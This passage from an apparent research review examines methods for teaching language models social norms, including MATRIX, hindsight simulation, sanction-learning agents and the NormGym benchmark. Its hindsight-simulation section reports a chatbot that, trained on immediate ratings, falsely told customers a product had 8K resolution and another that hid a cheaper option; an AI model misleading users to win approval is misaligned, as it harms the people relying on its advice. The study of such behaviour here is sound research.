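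The theorem relies mostly on stability, which Pang and colleagues support only by observing that most simulations produce no outlying critiques. In a long simulation, the second and third assumptions together imply that a typical critique, used alone, succeeds at least e^(−λ) of the time. If λ is 0.1, that is 90 per cent, and the inequality then requires the fixed critique to succeed at most 48 per cent of the time on every request. For every value of λ, the typical simulated critique has to succeed more often than the fixed critique does on its best request, which is close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

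Pang and colleagues argue that ξ is small because general principles are hard for a model to apply. But ξ is a maximum over all requests, including easy ones. If a user asks for the capital of France, almost any critique will leave a good answer intact, so ξ should be close to 1. With ξ at 0.95, a typical simulated critique would have to succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time, even on difficult requests.

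The proof also assumes that the number of interactions can grow without limit, whereas the experiments stop at 12. Constitutional AI's principles are fixed, but its critiques can vary. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer simulation to written principles, and the case for MATRIX depends on the experiments.

### MATRIX against written rules

The main experiments used Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, an open model without safety training, in versions with up to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 100 questions from each of four datasets. Anthropic's RLHF dataset mixes harmful and harmless requests, and the other three contain only harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the 30-billion-parameter model trained with MATRIX won and lost. The rest were ties.

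| Opponent | Anthropic | SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84–6 | 80–11 | 84–2 | 82–9 |
| Critique and revision with written rules | 89–5 | 81–11 | 76–6 | 90–6 |
| Preferences labelled by a model | 84–10 | 80–15 | 71–10 | 72–10 |
| Stable Alignment, simplified | 80–4 | 80–7 | 78–13 | 73–13 |
| RLCD | 66–21 | 62–18 | 44–41 | 50–33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65–26 | 64–30 | 74–21 | 58–33 |

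The second and third rows are versions of the two stages of Constitutional AI. RLCD trains on pairs of answers that a model wrote under contrasting prompts, and it came closest to MATRIX without simulating anything.

The results for written rules look suspiciously bad. On three of the four datasets, the model trained with critique and revision lost to MATRIX by a wider margin than the original model did, so this version of the method apparently didn't help. In one sample, the model trained on machine-labelled preferences apologises for a previous response that doesn't exist, then tells the user that burning a car to destroy evidence should be reserved for extreme circumstances. MATRIX clearly beat these implementations, but a stronger implementation of written rules might have done much better.

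The comparison with Stable Alignment has a similar weakness. Stable Alignment's training code was unavailable, so Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the highest-rated answers instead of following its three-stage procedure. They also used their own base model for the peer feedback, while the original method used stronger OpenAI models.

GPT-4 was told to consider depth and detail as well as harm, which favoured long answers. When it judged only harmlessness on Anthropic's questions, MATRIX still won, but by less. Its result against RLCD went from 66–21 to 46–16, and against machine-labelled preferences from 84–10 to 72–10. The scores also vary between experiments. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model using MATRIX beat GPT-3.5-Turbo 57–33 on Anthropic's questions in the main comparison, and 66–6 in another.

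The human evaluation used 100 harmful questions from SafeRLHF. Thirty-five volunteers each compared 25 pairs of anonymous answers, giving 875 ratings. They preferred the 13-billion-parameter MATRIX model to GPT-4, and a second set of 875 ratings also favoured the 30-billion-parameter version. The result was striking in early 2024, but GPT-4 is now long out of date.

Even then, the result was about how the models refused. When asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 refused in one sentence. The MATRIX model wrote four paragraphs about criminal penalties, air pollution, damage to nearby plants and the value of legal advice. It also offered help to anyone "concerned about protecting evidence", which is the opposite of what the user wanted. People may reasonably prefer an explained refusal to a curt one, but that preference doesn't show that the smaller model understood social norms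 better.

### Norms the model does not know

Pang and colleagues attribute MATRIX's success to "activating the knowledge about societal norms already inherent in LLMs". They argue that a model learns many norms from its original training text but often fails to use them, and that playing the roles of the people affected leads it to apply them.

One of their experiments, which used different models to write the first answer and to run the simulation, fits the explanation that the simulator supplies the knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion-parameter simulator beat GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when the sizes were reversed. The simulator's ability therefore mattered more than that of the model that wrote the first answer.

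If they are right, MATRIX can't teach a norm the model hasn't already learned. Suppose a user moves to a town where newcomers are supposed to visit their neighbours first, and asks for advice on settling in. A model that hasn't learned this custom will simulate neighbours who don't mind waiting for an invitation. The simulation shows no harm, so the model keeps its mistaken advice. Nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake, because the same model plays the neighbours, checks the events and writes the critiques.

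Silly rules are especially hard to learn from simulated consequences. A model can predict the losses of a theft victim, but breaking an arbitrary dress code has no consequence except other people's reactions, which a model can't predict unless it has already learned the rule. The tests of MATRIX didn't expose this limit because they mostly concerned conduct, such as robbery and arson, that nearly every model identifies as wrong.

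Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, try to make the simulator depend less on moral knowledge. Their simulator predicts chains of events that might follow from an answer and estimates how likely, severe and distant each event is. It then identifies the groups most affected and describes their concerns. The original model uses this feedback to revise its answer, and the revisions become training data for DPO. Sun and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't share human values, because its job is to predict events. This division of labour is sensible, but someone still has to decide which predicted events are bad enough to change the answer.

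Sun and colleagues tested the method on a case modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a manager asks for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine to pass it. The model's first answer explained how to build it. After the simulator predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, the model strongly advised against the plan. The question left out names and dates, but a model trained on years of news about the scandal could still recognise it. The example is therefore better evidence that the method activates knowledge the model already has than that it can foresee consequences.

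Of the errors that Sun and colleagues found in the simulator's predictions, 72 per cent were causal, such as predicting an event that wouldn't follow from the one before. They also found that the simulator could miss a harmful request in a long, convoluted story.

### What acting out the scene adds

A model might get much of the same benefit just by thinking about the people affected. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) prompts a model to name at least six affected parties, and something uncertain about each, before it gives ethical advice. Pang and colleagues didn't compare MATRIX with a prompt like this, so it is unclear how much the simulated characters' actions contributed.

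Sun and colleagues compared their method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-4o-mini as both the main model and the simulator, and GPT-4o as the judge, simulation won 71–23 on SafeRLHF and 55–41 on WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes elaborate jailbreaks. Its advantage on SafeRLHF was larger, 83–9, when the main model was the older Vicuna. Sun and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model already has much of the information the simulation would provide.

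*Augur* (2026) found something similar in a stricter test, though it studied product and policy decisions and didn't train models on norms. Four models judged the same cases with and without a simulation of people's reactions. The simulation didn't improve their verdicts overall, according to a rule set in advance. It helped most in cases where a model could infer little from the decision's title.

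Training on reasoning about consequences may also work without simulated characters. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a dataset of such reasoning. The models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests. Wu and colleagues attribute both jailbreaks and needless refusals to models reacting to alarming words instead of likely outcomes.

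### Rating an answer in hindsight

A simulated outcome can also change how people rate an answer. In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges a conversation when it ends, before anyone has acted on the advice. The rating therefore depends partly on what the rater expects to happen, and a model can raise its rating by making false promises. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, notes that developers still rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

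*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy, finds out whether the product meets a stated requirement, and only then gives feedback. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer and simulates the outcome.

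In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have 8K, with A at $1,860 and C at $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't specified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

Liang and colleagues measure the benefit to the customer separately from the rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. The table shows averages for Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

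| Feedback used in training | Rating | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot earned nearly perfect ratings, while at least 71 per cent of its customers bought something unsuitable and would have been better off buying nothing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested models from the same experiments and found further evidence that training on immediate approval makes a model's statements depend less on whether they are true.

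Liang and colleagues found similar results with 200 human participants, who shopped with a version of Llama-3-8B trained with either immediate or hindsight feedback. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two chatbots about the same, 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for immediate feedback but stayed about the same for hindsight, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent with immediate feedback and 23 per cent with hindsight.

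The simulated customers who supplied the training data were asked only which of two shops gave more satisfactory service, with no rule to reward honesty. The chatbot became more truthful because false claims led to disappointed customers, and some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. This is better evidence than MATRIX provides that a model can learn an unwritten norm from simulated consequences.

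The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as the last row of the table suggests. Liang and colleagues explain that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. This works only if the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulator, which was easy to arrange in the shop because a list of features determines whether a purchase is suitable. No such list can determine whether a friend will find out that someone lied about having a fever.

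How far ahead the simulation looks matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A short simulation can therefore miss a harm that develops slowly.

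Training with hindsight also doesn't penalize misleading answers that the customer never discovers. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and claimed that nothing else was suitable. In the simulation, the customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals all the relevant information before the rating, which would expose the omission.

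Even giving the customer full information wouldn't help people outside the conversation, because only the customer gives feedback. A chatbot that found the customer a bargain on a stolen television could still get an excellent rating. MATRIX can at least include the television's owner in its simulation.

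## Learning a norm from who is sanctioned

A learner can infer a custom such as newcomers visiting their neighbours first from the neighbours' reactions, but not from simulated consequences. Such reactions can uphold a norm whatever it forbids. Suppose someone gains 2 points by breaking a rule, others notice half the time, and the offender loses 6 points when they react. The expected loss is 3 points, which exceeds the gain, so it is better to comply whether the rule forbids lying or wearing a hat indoors. It is harder to explain why anyone takes the trouble to punish, although the burden is very small once nearly everyone complies. Wynn and colleagues cite models by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which a weak tendency to copy the majority can sustain punishment despite its burden on the punisher, and conclude that a group can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule.

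Norms permit things as well as forbid them. Wynn and colleagues point out that "One is free to choose what books to read" is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous books. So a learner can get information when nobody reacts, as well as when someone frowns. If someone walks in wearing a hat and nobody objects, hats are probably allowed.

### Agents that punish as the group does

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that use both kinds of evidence. The agents move around a small simulated world and can zap one another with a beam at short range. Whenever one agent could zap another, the simulation records what that agent saw and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives the whole record but can't see the others' rewards or strategies. Vinitsky and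 colleagues compare the record to a shared database of dashcam footage showing when drivers did and didn't honk at one another.

Each agent trains a classifier on the record to predict, from a single image, whether the group would punish what it sees. The agent then receives an extra reward that depends on the classifier's prediction:

- +α if it punishes when the classifier predicts punishment
- −β if it punishes when the classifier predicts approval
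- 0 if it doesn't punish

In the main experiments, β is twice α. The agents also earn ordinary rewards for eating and are penalised when others zap them. They learn to enforce the norm from the extra reward and to comply with it from being zapped. The designers wrote the extra reward without specifying which behaviour to punish.

In one of the test games, red, green and blue berries share a field, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group eats more if it agrees on one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, while none favour blue. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating what others have planted. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and tend to turn grey after eating, which makes free riders easy to spot. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning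 up one of two kinds of pollution.

Groups with the classifier did better in both games. In the berry game, the dominant colour covered more than half the field on average, and total reward rose even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Agents in that game zapped each other about as often with the classifier as without it, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they zapped. They became more likely to punish free riders and anyone planting a minority colour, which showed other agents what to plant.

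The classifier amplifies whatever pattern appears first. If agents planted blue berries early on and punished free riders, the classifier learned to approve of blue, and the group could settle on a colour that none of them preferred to red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this realistic because many human norms are no better than the alternatives. A model trained on a simulated community's reactions could therefore learn a norm that is stable and well enforced but still bad.

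The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers partway through, because when training continued in the pollution game, total reward rose sharply and then fell. They couldn't establish the cause, but one of their explanations is that once agents stop doing something, nobody gets punished for it, so the classifier gets no more examples and may forget that the behaviour was forbidden. Anyone who joins a well-behaved community has the same difficulty, because a norm that everyone follows produces no sanctions to learn from.

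Making the sanctions public also helped. Agents that learned only from sanctions they observed directly still outperformed agents without a classifier, but by less, probably because each had far fewer examples. The classifier needs a visible cue. It can learn "zap grey agents" from one image because free riders are coloured grey in the simulation, but it couldn't recognise a broken promise from one image.

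### Taboos as practice

A sanction can teach an agent to avoid a harm that it would struggle to discover alone. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* with agents that forage for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison takes effect after a delay, and an agent may have eaten several other things by then, so it cannot easily tell which berry made it ill. When eating the poisonous berry is taboo and other agents punish it soon after, agents learn to avoid it better. The penalty for betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma had the same advantage of coming soon after the offence.

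Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, surprisingly raised the group's overall returns, even though it ruled out good food and created more occasions for punishment. This taboo is a silly rule. An earlier paper by the same researchers (2020) gives the example of a rule about what colour to wear to a funeral. Köster and colleagues explain that such a rule can help agents learn how to enforce and comply with norms in general, which improves enforcement of the norms that matter.

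Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) had already argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that silly rules are valuable to AI systems that have to live with human norms. A designer who removes all the pointless customs from a simulated society, to give a cleaner training signal, may therefore deprive agents of some useful practice. But the berry experiment supports only part of this argument. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, its classifier was hand-crafted rather than learned, so the designers decided which berries were taboo. The experiment shows that enforcing a useful taboo helps agents learn, and that a useless taboo can help them learn to enforce, but not that a group left to itself would choose the useful one.

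### Conventions that nobody enforces

Language models can also arrive at a shared standard without any punishment. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen copies each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each copy remembers its last five games. Its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population, so nothing rewards agreement across the group.

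The whole population still settled on one letter. This took about fifteen rounds of play with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with the older Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also converged. The models' weights didn't change, so each agent learned only from the recent games in its prompt.

Some letters won much more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, A always won because the agents strongly preferred it from the start. In the main experiment, which used ten letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference when they had no memory, but their populations still favoured particular letters.

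Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in a game with only two letters, M and Q. In their first game, the agents had no significant preference. After a match they repeated the successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after a mismatch they switched 97.3 per cent of the time, which still favoured neither letter. An asymmetry appeared in the third game. After one particular sequence of two mismatches, agents chose M 84.8 per cent of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Differences like this determine which letter agents encounter in successful games, and success then reinforces it.

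A developer who tests each simulated person separately for bias could therefore find none and still build a community that reliably teaches a biased convention. A convention can also be overturned after it forms. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the whole population switched once there were enough of these agents. It took more of them to overturn the letter that the model's populations tended to favour.

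These conventions are only partly norms, because both players lose equally from a mismatch and neither treats the other's choice as a violation. A newcomer to such a population could do well by copying the most common letter. In a community that enforces norms, the newcomer has to work out which common behaviours are compulsory.

### A newcomer in NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn a norm from who is sanctioned. In its simulation, a newcomer enters a café, represented as a grid, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals to complete in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and at each step it can move one square or wait. Every agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt to show which of three social groups it belongs to. A hidden norm applies to everyone, and any agent that breaks it gets a red X, visible to all, for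 one step.

Li and colleagues wrote 50 such norms. They made them arbitrary so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling customs from its original training.

- **Access** norms (12) restrict where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** norms (11) restrict how or when agents move. They may have to walk clockwise around the edge, or move only on even-numbered turns.
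- **Coordination** norms (16) prescribe the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag.
- **Allocation** norms (11) divide up shared resources. Each shirt colour may have its own door, or agents may have to fill the seats from left to right.

The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a penalty for being sanctioned. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. A single violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals and outweighs the gain from any shortcut.

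This reward is similar to the explicit moral rewards because a rule the designers wrote determines when the X appears, just as a rule determined the penalty for betraying a cooperator. The other agents are scripted, and none of them decides to punish anybody. But here the learner sees other agents being penalized as well as itself, and has to infer the rule from who got an X and who didn't.

The language models in the main test don't train on this reward. Their prompt lists the points and includes a warning that a social norm may apply, and they have 200 steps to find out what it is. At every step, the model chooses an action and writes down its current belief about the norm. At least one of the scripted agents ignores the norm during these steps, because otherwise there might be no violations to observe.

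The model then uses its final belief in new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues designed each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The table shows the percentage of episodes with joint success, which means reaching both goals without any violation.

| Model | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, unfamiliar place |
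|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

Newer models than these now exist and may do better. Ministral was the best of four small open models.

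The last row is the most informative. GPT-5.6 Sol fell 56 points short of a perfect score when it had to discover the norm, but only about 9 short when it was told the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing the rule, rather than from being unable or unwilling to follow it. A developer who can state a norm will get much better results by stating it than by leaving one of these models to learn it from other people's reactions.

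People achieved 88 per cent, but Li and colleagues report only the best human performance on each norm. Their 50 participants each played two of the 25 norms, so on average each norm's figure is the best of four attempts. The results were meant to show that people can solve the tasks, and they do, but they are weak evidence of how well an average person would do.

### What the models learned from

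The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it. Li and colleagues found that beliefs improved most after the model's own violations, less after it saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others behave acceptably. Most human participants reported relying either on watching others or equally on others and their own violations.

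In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents mustn't move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made such moves 173 times without getting an X. The model revised its conclusion only at step 96, when its own move was penalized.

Every violation in NormGym gets an X, so any one of those 173 moves was enough to refute the belief. A Bayesian learner, which weighs candidate rules by how well each predicts the evidence, would have dropped it almost at once. The model seems not to have counted unpunished behaviour as evidence.

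The test's design may explain some of this. The prompt includes text when the newcomer has been sanctioned, while an X on another agent appears only in the picture. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn more from its own mistakes. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the 173 moves. The model's memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five older ones in which a sanction occurred. There were about three of these moves per step, so about thirty would have been within the last ten steps at any time.

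The models also inferred many rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent were spurious and another 29 per cent repeated the instructions. In one case, it correctly inferred that the queue bends left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Sanctions are bad at correcting this kind of error, because an agent gets an X for breaking a real rule but not for obeying an imaginary one.

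### Training on the penalty

Li and colleagues also used the reward to train agents from scratch. They trained a separate deep Q-network for each norm over a million steps. This standard type of network estimates the future reward of each possible action. The better of two designs achieved 12.7 per cent joint success in the café and 2.0 per cent elsewhere.

The penalty changed what these networks learned, but they mainly learned to stand still. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the better design scored 98.3 per cent on its goals, though it usually broke the norm on the way. With them, it scored 16.0 per cent. It waited on more than half of its steps, and in a fifth of the test episodes it only waited. This is unsurprising, because an agent that waits through a 200-step training episode loses 20 points, the same as for one violation. Reaching both goals earns 20 points, so an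 agent that expects to break the norm more than about twice on the way scores better by not moving.

Extra points for getting closer to the goal got the networks moving again and raised the better design's task score to 54.7 per cent, but its joint success fell to 7.3 per cent. A fixed penalty produced nearly perfect compliance in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the learner chose between two actions and the offence depended only on the partner's last move. A penalty that depends on the shape of a queue or the colour of a shirt is much harder for the learner to connect with its cause, even though it is just as explicit to the designer.

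In the more ambitious experiment, Li and colleagues tried to teach a general ability to learn norms by using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that can read images. They trained a separate copy for each of the four families on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In the exercises, the model picked the hidden norm from a list, chose a permissible action, judged whether another agent's move broke the norm, or alternated between actions and judgments.

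| Training exercise | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permissible action | 2.0% |
| Judge another agent's move | 0.0% |
| Actions and judgments | 13.7% |

The model got better at the exercises. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent on norms it hadn't trained on, and at choosing actions from 26.0 to 55.7 per cent. Little of this improvement carried over to a full episode, in which the model has to gather its own evidence and then act on it. After training, it still hardly revised its beliefs when it watched other agents.

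Even the 13.7 per cent is uncertain, because it comes from only 51 episodes, three for each of 17 norms. The best model succeeded in seven of them and the next best in two. The copies that practised only judging moves also started at a disadvantage, because the other three exercises began with supervised fine-tuning on successful episodes by other language models. Combining actions and judgments looks promising, but an experiment with one training run per family and so few successes can't establish that it works, or how a larger model would respond.

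### Copying what nobody requires

Wynn and colleagues' debate, with its hidden rule and "No response", tests the same ability in conversation. The newcomer, a small Gemma model, answers difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two established agents, whose reasoning would help it if it followed the rule. There are 48 rules about how to write, such as including a smiley face, writing exactly three paragraphs, or using the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually moves from only watching to always taking part.

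Memory wasn't enough to learn the rule. With a record of its last ten debates in the prompt, the newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. Replacing Gemma with a Claude Sonnet model hardly helped. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, in which a second model rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four versions:

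- **Direct Edit** makes the message consistent with transcripts of the established agents' conversations.
- **Infer and Edit** first writes down the rule that the transcripts seem to follow, then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that the community accepted with ones that it rejected.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe about the norm, and revises them after every debate.

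All four could help, but their results were uneven. Direct Edit was the most reliable, with an average success rate of 61 per cent. Infer and Edit followed the norm 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B as the second model, 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Rules that only required adding a symbol or phrase were the easiest. Rules about exact counts, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, had an average success rate of 17 per cent. With Direct Edit, Qwen followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time but followed the same rule with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time, so it evidently hadn't learned the general idea of a required first word.

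Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a dedicated component for learning norms, but part of the benefit may come simply from differences in the prompts. The newcomer with only a memory is encouraged to re-establish dialogue if others won't engage, but isn't told that a hidden rule exists. The prompts for Infer and Edit and for Contrastive explain that agents who break a hidden norm get unhelpful replies, and instruct the model to find the norm. Testing a newcomer with a memory and that hint would show how much the dedicated component adds.

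The modules also copied behaviour that nobody enforced. In another experiment, individual established agents had personal habits, such as always including a star, besides the shared norm. The better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied, and many modules copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this norm but also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message.

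This is over-imitation, and some of it is sensible. If adding a star carries no penalty and leaving out the required symbol means exclusion, a newcomer that isn't sure which symbol matters should include them all. Direct Edit is also explicitly instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, so some copying is expected. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A selective learner would drop the sonnet and keep the norm. But accuracy and norm-following both fell sharply for nearly every combination of module and model, and with Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half.

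Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they do better than the models because they copy less when copying has a drawback for them. The models could have learned from the transcripts that sonnets are optional, since an established agent never writes them and still gets answers. Learning this requires the kind of inference from unpunished behaviour that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make 173 times.

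NormGym includes a similar test with a better result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as waiting after every move or leaving by the same door. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the norm itself. It did worse on the other two, which both forbid a particular door. In one of them, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

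Several differences favour NormGym. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those in the normative modules, and Li and colleagues used only norms that it had already mastered. An X appears at the moment of the offence, whereas a refusal to answer could be a reaction to anything in the message. NormGym's test is harder in one respect, because every other agent shares the habit, so there is no exception to learn from.

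The two studies also measure different things. Wynn and colleagues count each copied habit, whereas joint success in NormGym requires only that a model reach its goals without breaking the norm, so a model that paused after every move could still succeed. The perfect scores therefore show that the distraction didn't stop the model from following the norm, but not that the model ignored the distraction. The many imaginary rules in the models' final beliefs suggest that over-imitation, or something close to it, occurs in NormGym too.

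### Writing the norm down after watching people

If models follow stated norms well but infer them badly, researchers can infer the norms for them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. In a collision, both players lose all their points, and then the vehicle loses a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150.

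The researchers recorded 3,456 games between human players and compared the successful games with the unsuccessful ones. They identified three principles and found a way to measure each.

- **Outcome predictability** means that both players can soon tell who will cross first. A model trained on the games estimates the probability of each of the three outcomes, and the measure is their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely.
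- **Value alignment** means that one player claims priority while the other yields. The measure gives each player an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In good games the two angles soon add up to about 90°. A lower total means that both are racing, and a higher one that both are holding back.
- **Advantage awareness** means that the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first.

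Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained small, fast policies to reproduce its decisions. In games with people, the policy based on the three principles earned a combined score nearly four times that of the policy based on a plain description of the task, and 43 per cent higher than that of pairs of humans. But its score was only 12 per cent higher than that of a policy based on a prompt that put avoiding collisions first, so most of the improvement over the plain description may have come from crashing less often.

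The researchers also trained agents to imitate the human players. In games between artificial agents, none of the imitators did as well as the policy with the stated principles. The imitator trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the lack of examples of players recovering from a bad start. Using the principles as terms in a reinforcement-learning reward also worked, but agents trained on the game's points alone did poorly.

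So the norm came from interaction, but the model received it as an explicit instruction or reward. The model then doesn't have to make the inference that models tend to get wrong, as long as people can find the norm in the data. Yang and colleagues found theirs by comparing high-scoring games with low-scoring ones, not by looking at who was sanctioned. That method works for norms that help people coordinate, but it would miss a silly rule, because following one doesn't improve anybody's score.

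## Data, labour and computation

Yang and colleagues had to record 3,456 games between people before they could write down a norm. Other methods need labels, prompts, a simulated world or help from other models before training can begin, and the amounts vary widely.

The table compares five methods. Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, represents human preference data because Meta published detailed figures. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers. The row for Constitutional AI uses figures from Bai and colleagues' original experiments. A100s and V100s are Nvidia chips for AI training. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

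| Method | Human labels | Prompts or scenarios | Simulated exchanges | Helper models | Hardware and time | What the environment must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for betrayal | None | One game, with varying previous moves | 5,000 plays against Tit-for-Tat, or 3,000 against another learner | None | One A100 or V100; time not given | The model's move and the opponent's previous one |
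| Llama 2's preference data | About 1.4 million comparisons | Written by the annotators | None | Two reward models | – | Two answers to compare |
| Constitutional AI | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, none of harmfulness | 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harm and 135,296 others | None | A grading model and a reward model | – | The text of the answers |
| Stable Alignment | None new | 9,662 questions | About 169,000 training examples | Three OpenAI models as agents, ChatGPT as observer | Eight A100s for about 10 hours | Peers' ratings and comments |
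| MATRIX | None new | 12,000 requests | Up to 12 actions per request | None | About 342 seconds per simulated request; hardware not given | Simulated consequences |

Game plays and preference comparisons are very different units of data. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennant and colleagues limited the model to two tokens per play, so 5,000 plays produce at most 10,000 tokens, about as much text as a long magazine article. For Llama 2, an annotator may read hundreds of words to produce one label. Tennant and colleagues also saved memory by storing the model's weights at low precision and training only about 5 per cent as many parameters as the model contains. They suggest that their method might be more cost-effective than preference data, but they don't compare the costs. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons also cover far more conduct than one move in one game.

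The amount of data Stable Alignment needs is also unclear. Liu and colleagues give 169,000 examples in the main text, but their appendix mentions about 42,000 for version 1.0 of the data and 93,800 for version 2.0, which together make only about 135,800. The 10 hours cover only training. The simulation ran beforehand on OpenAI's models, and the researchers don't report its cost.

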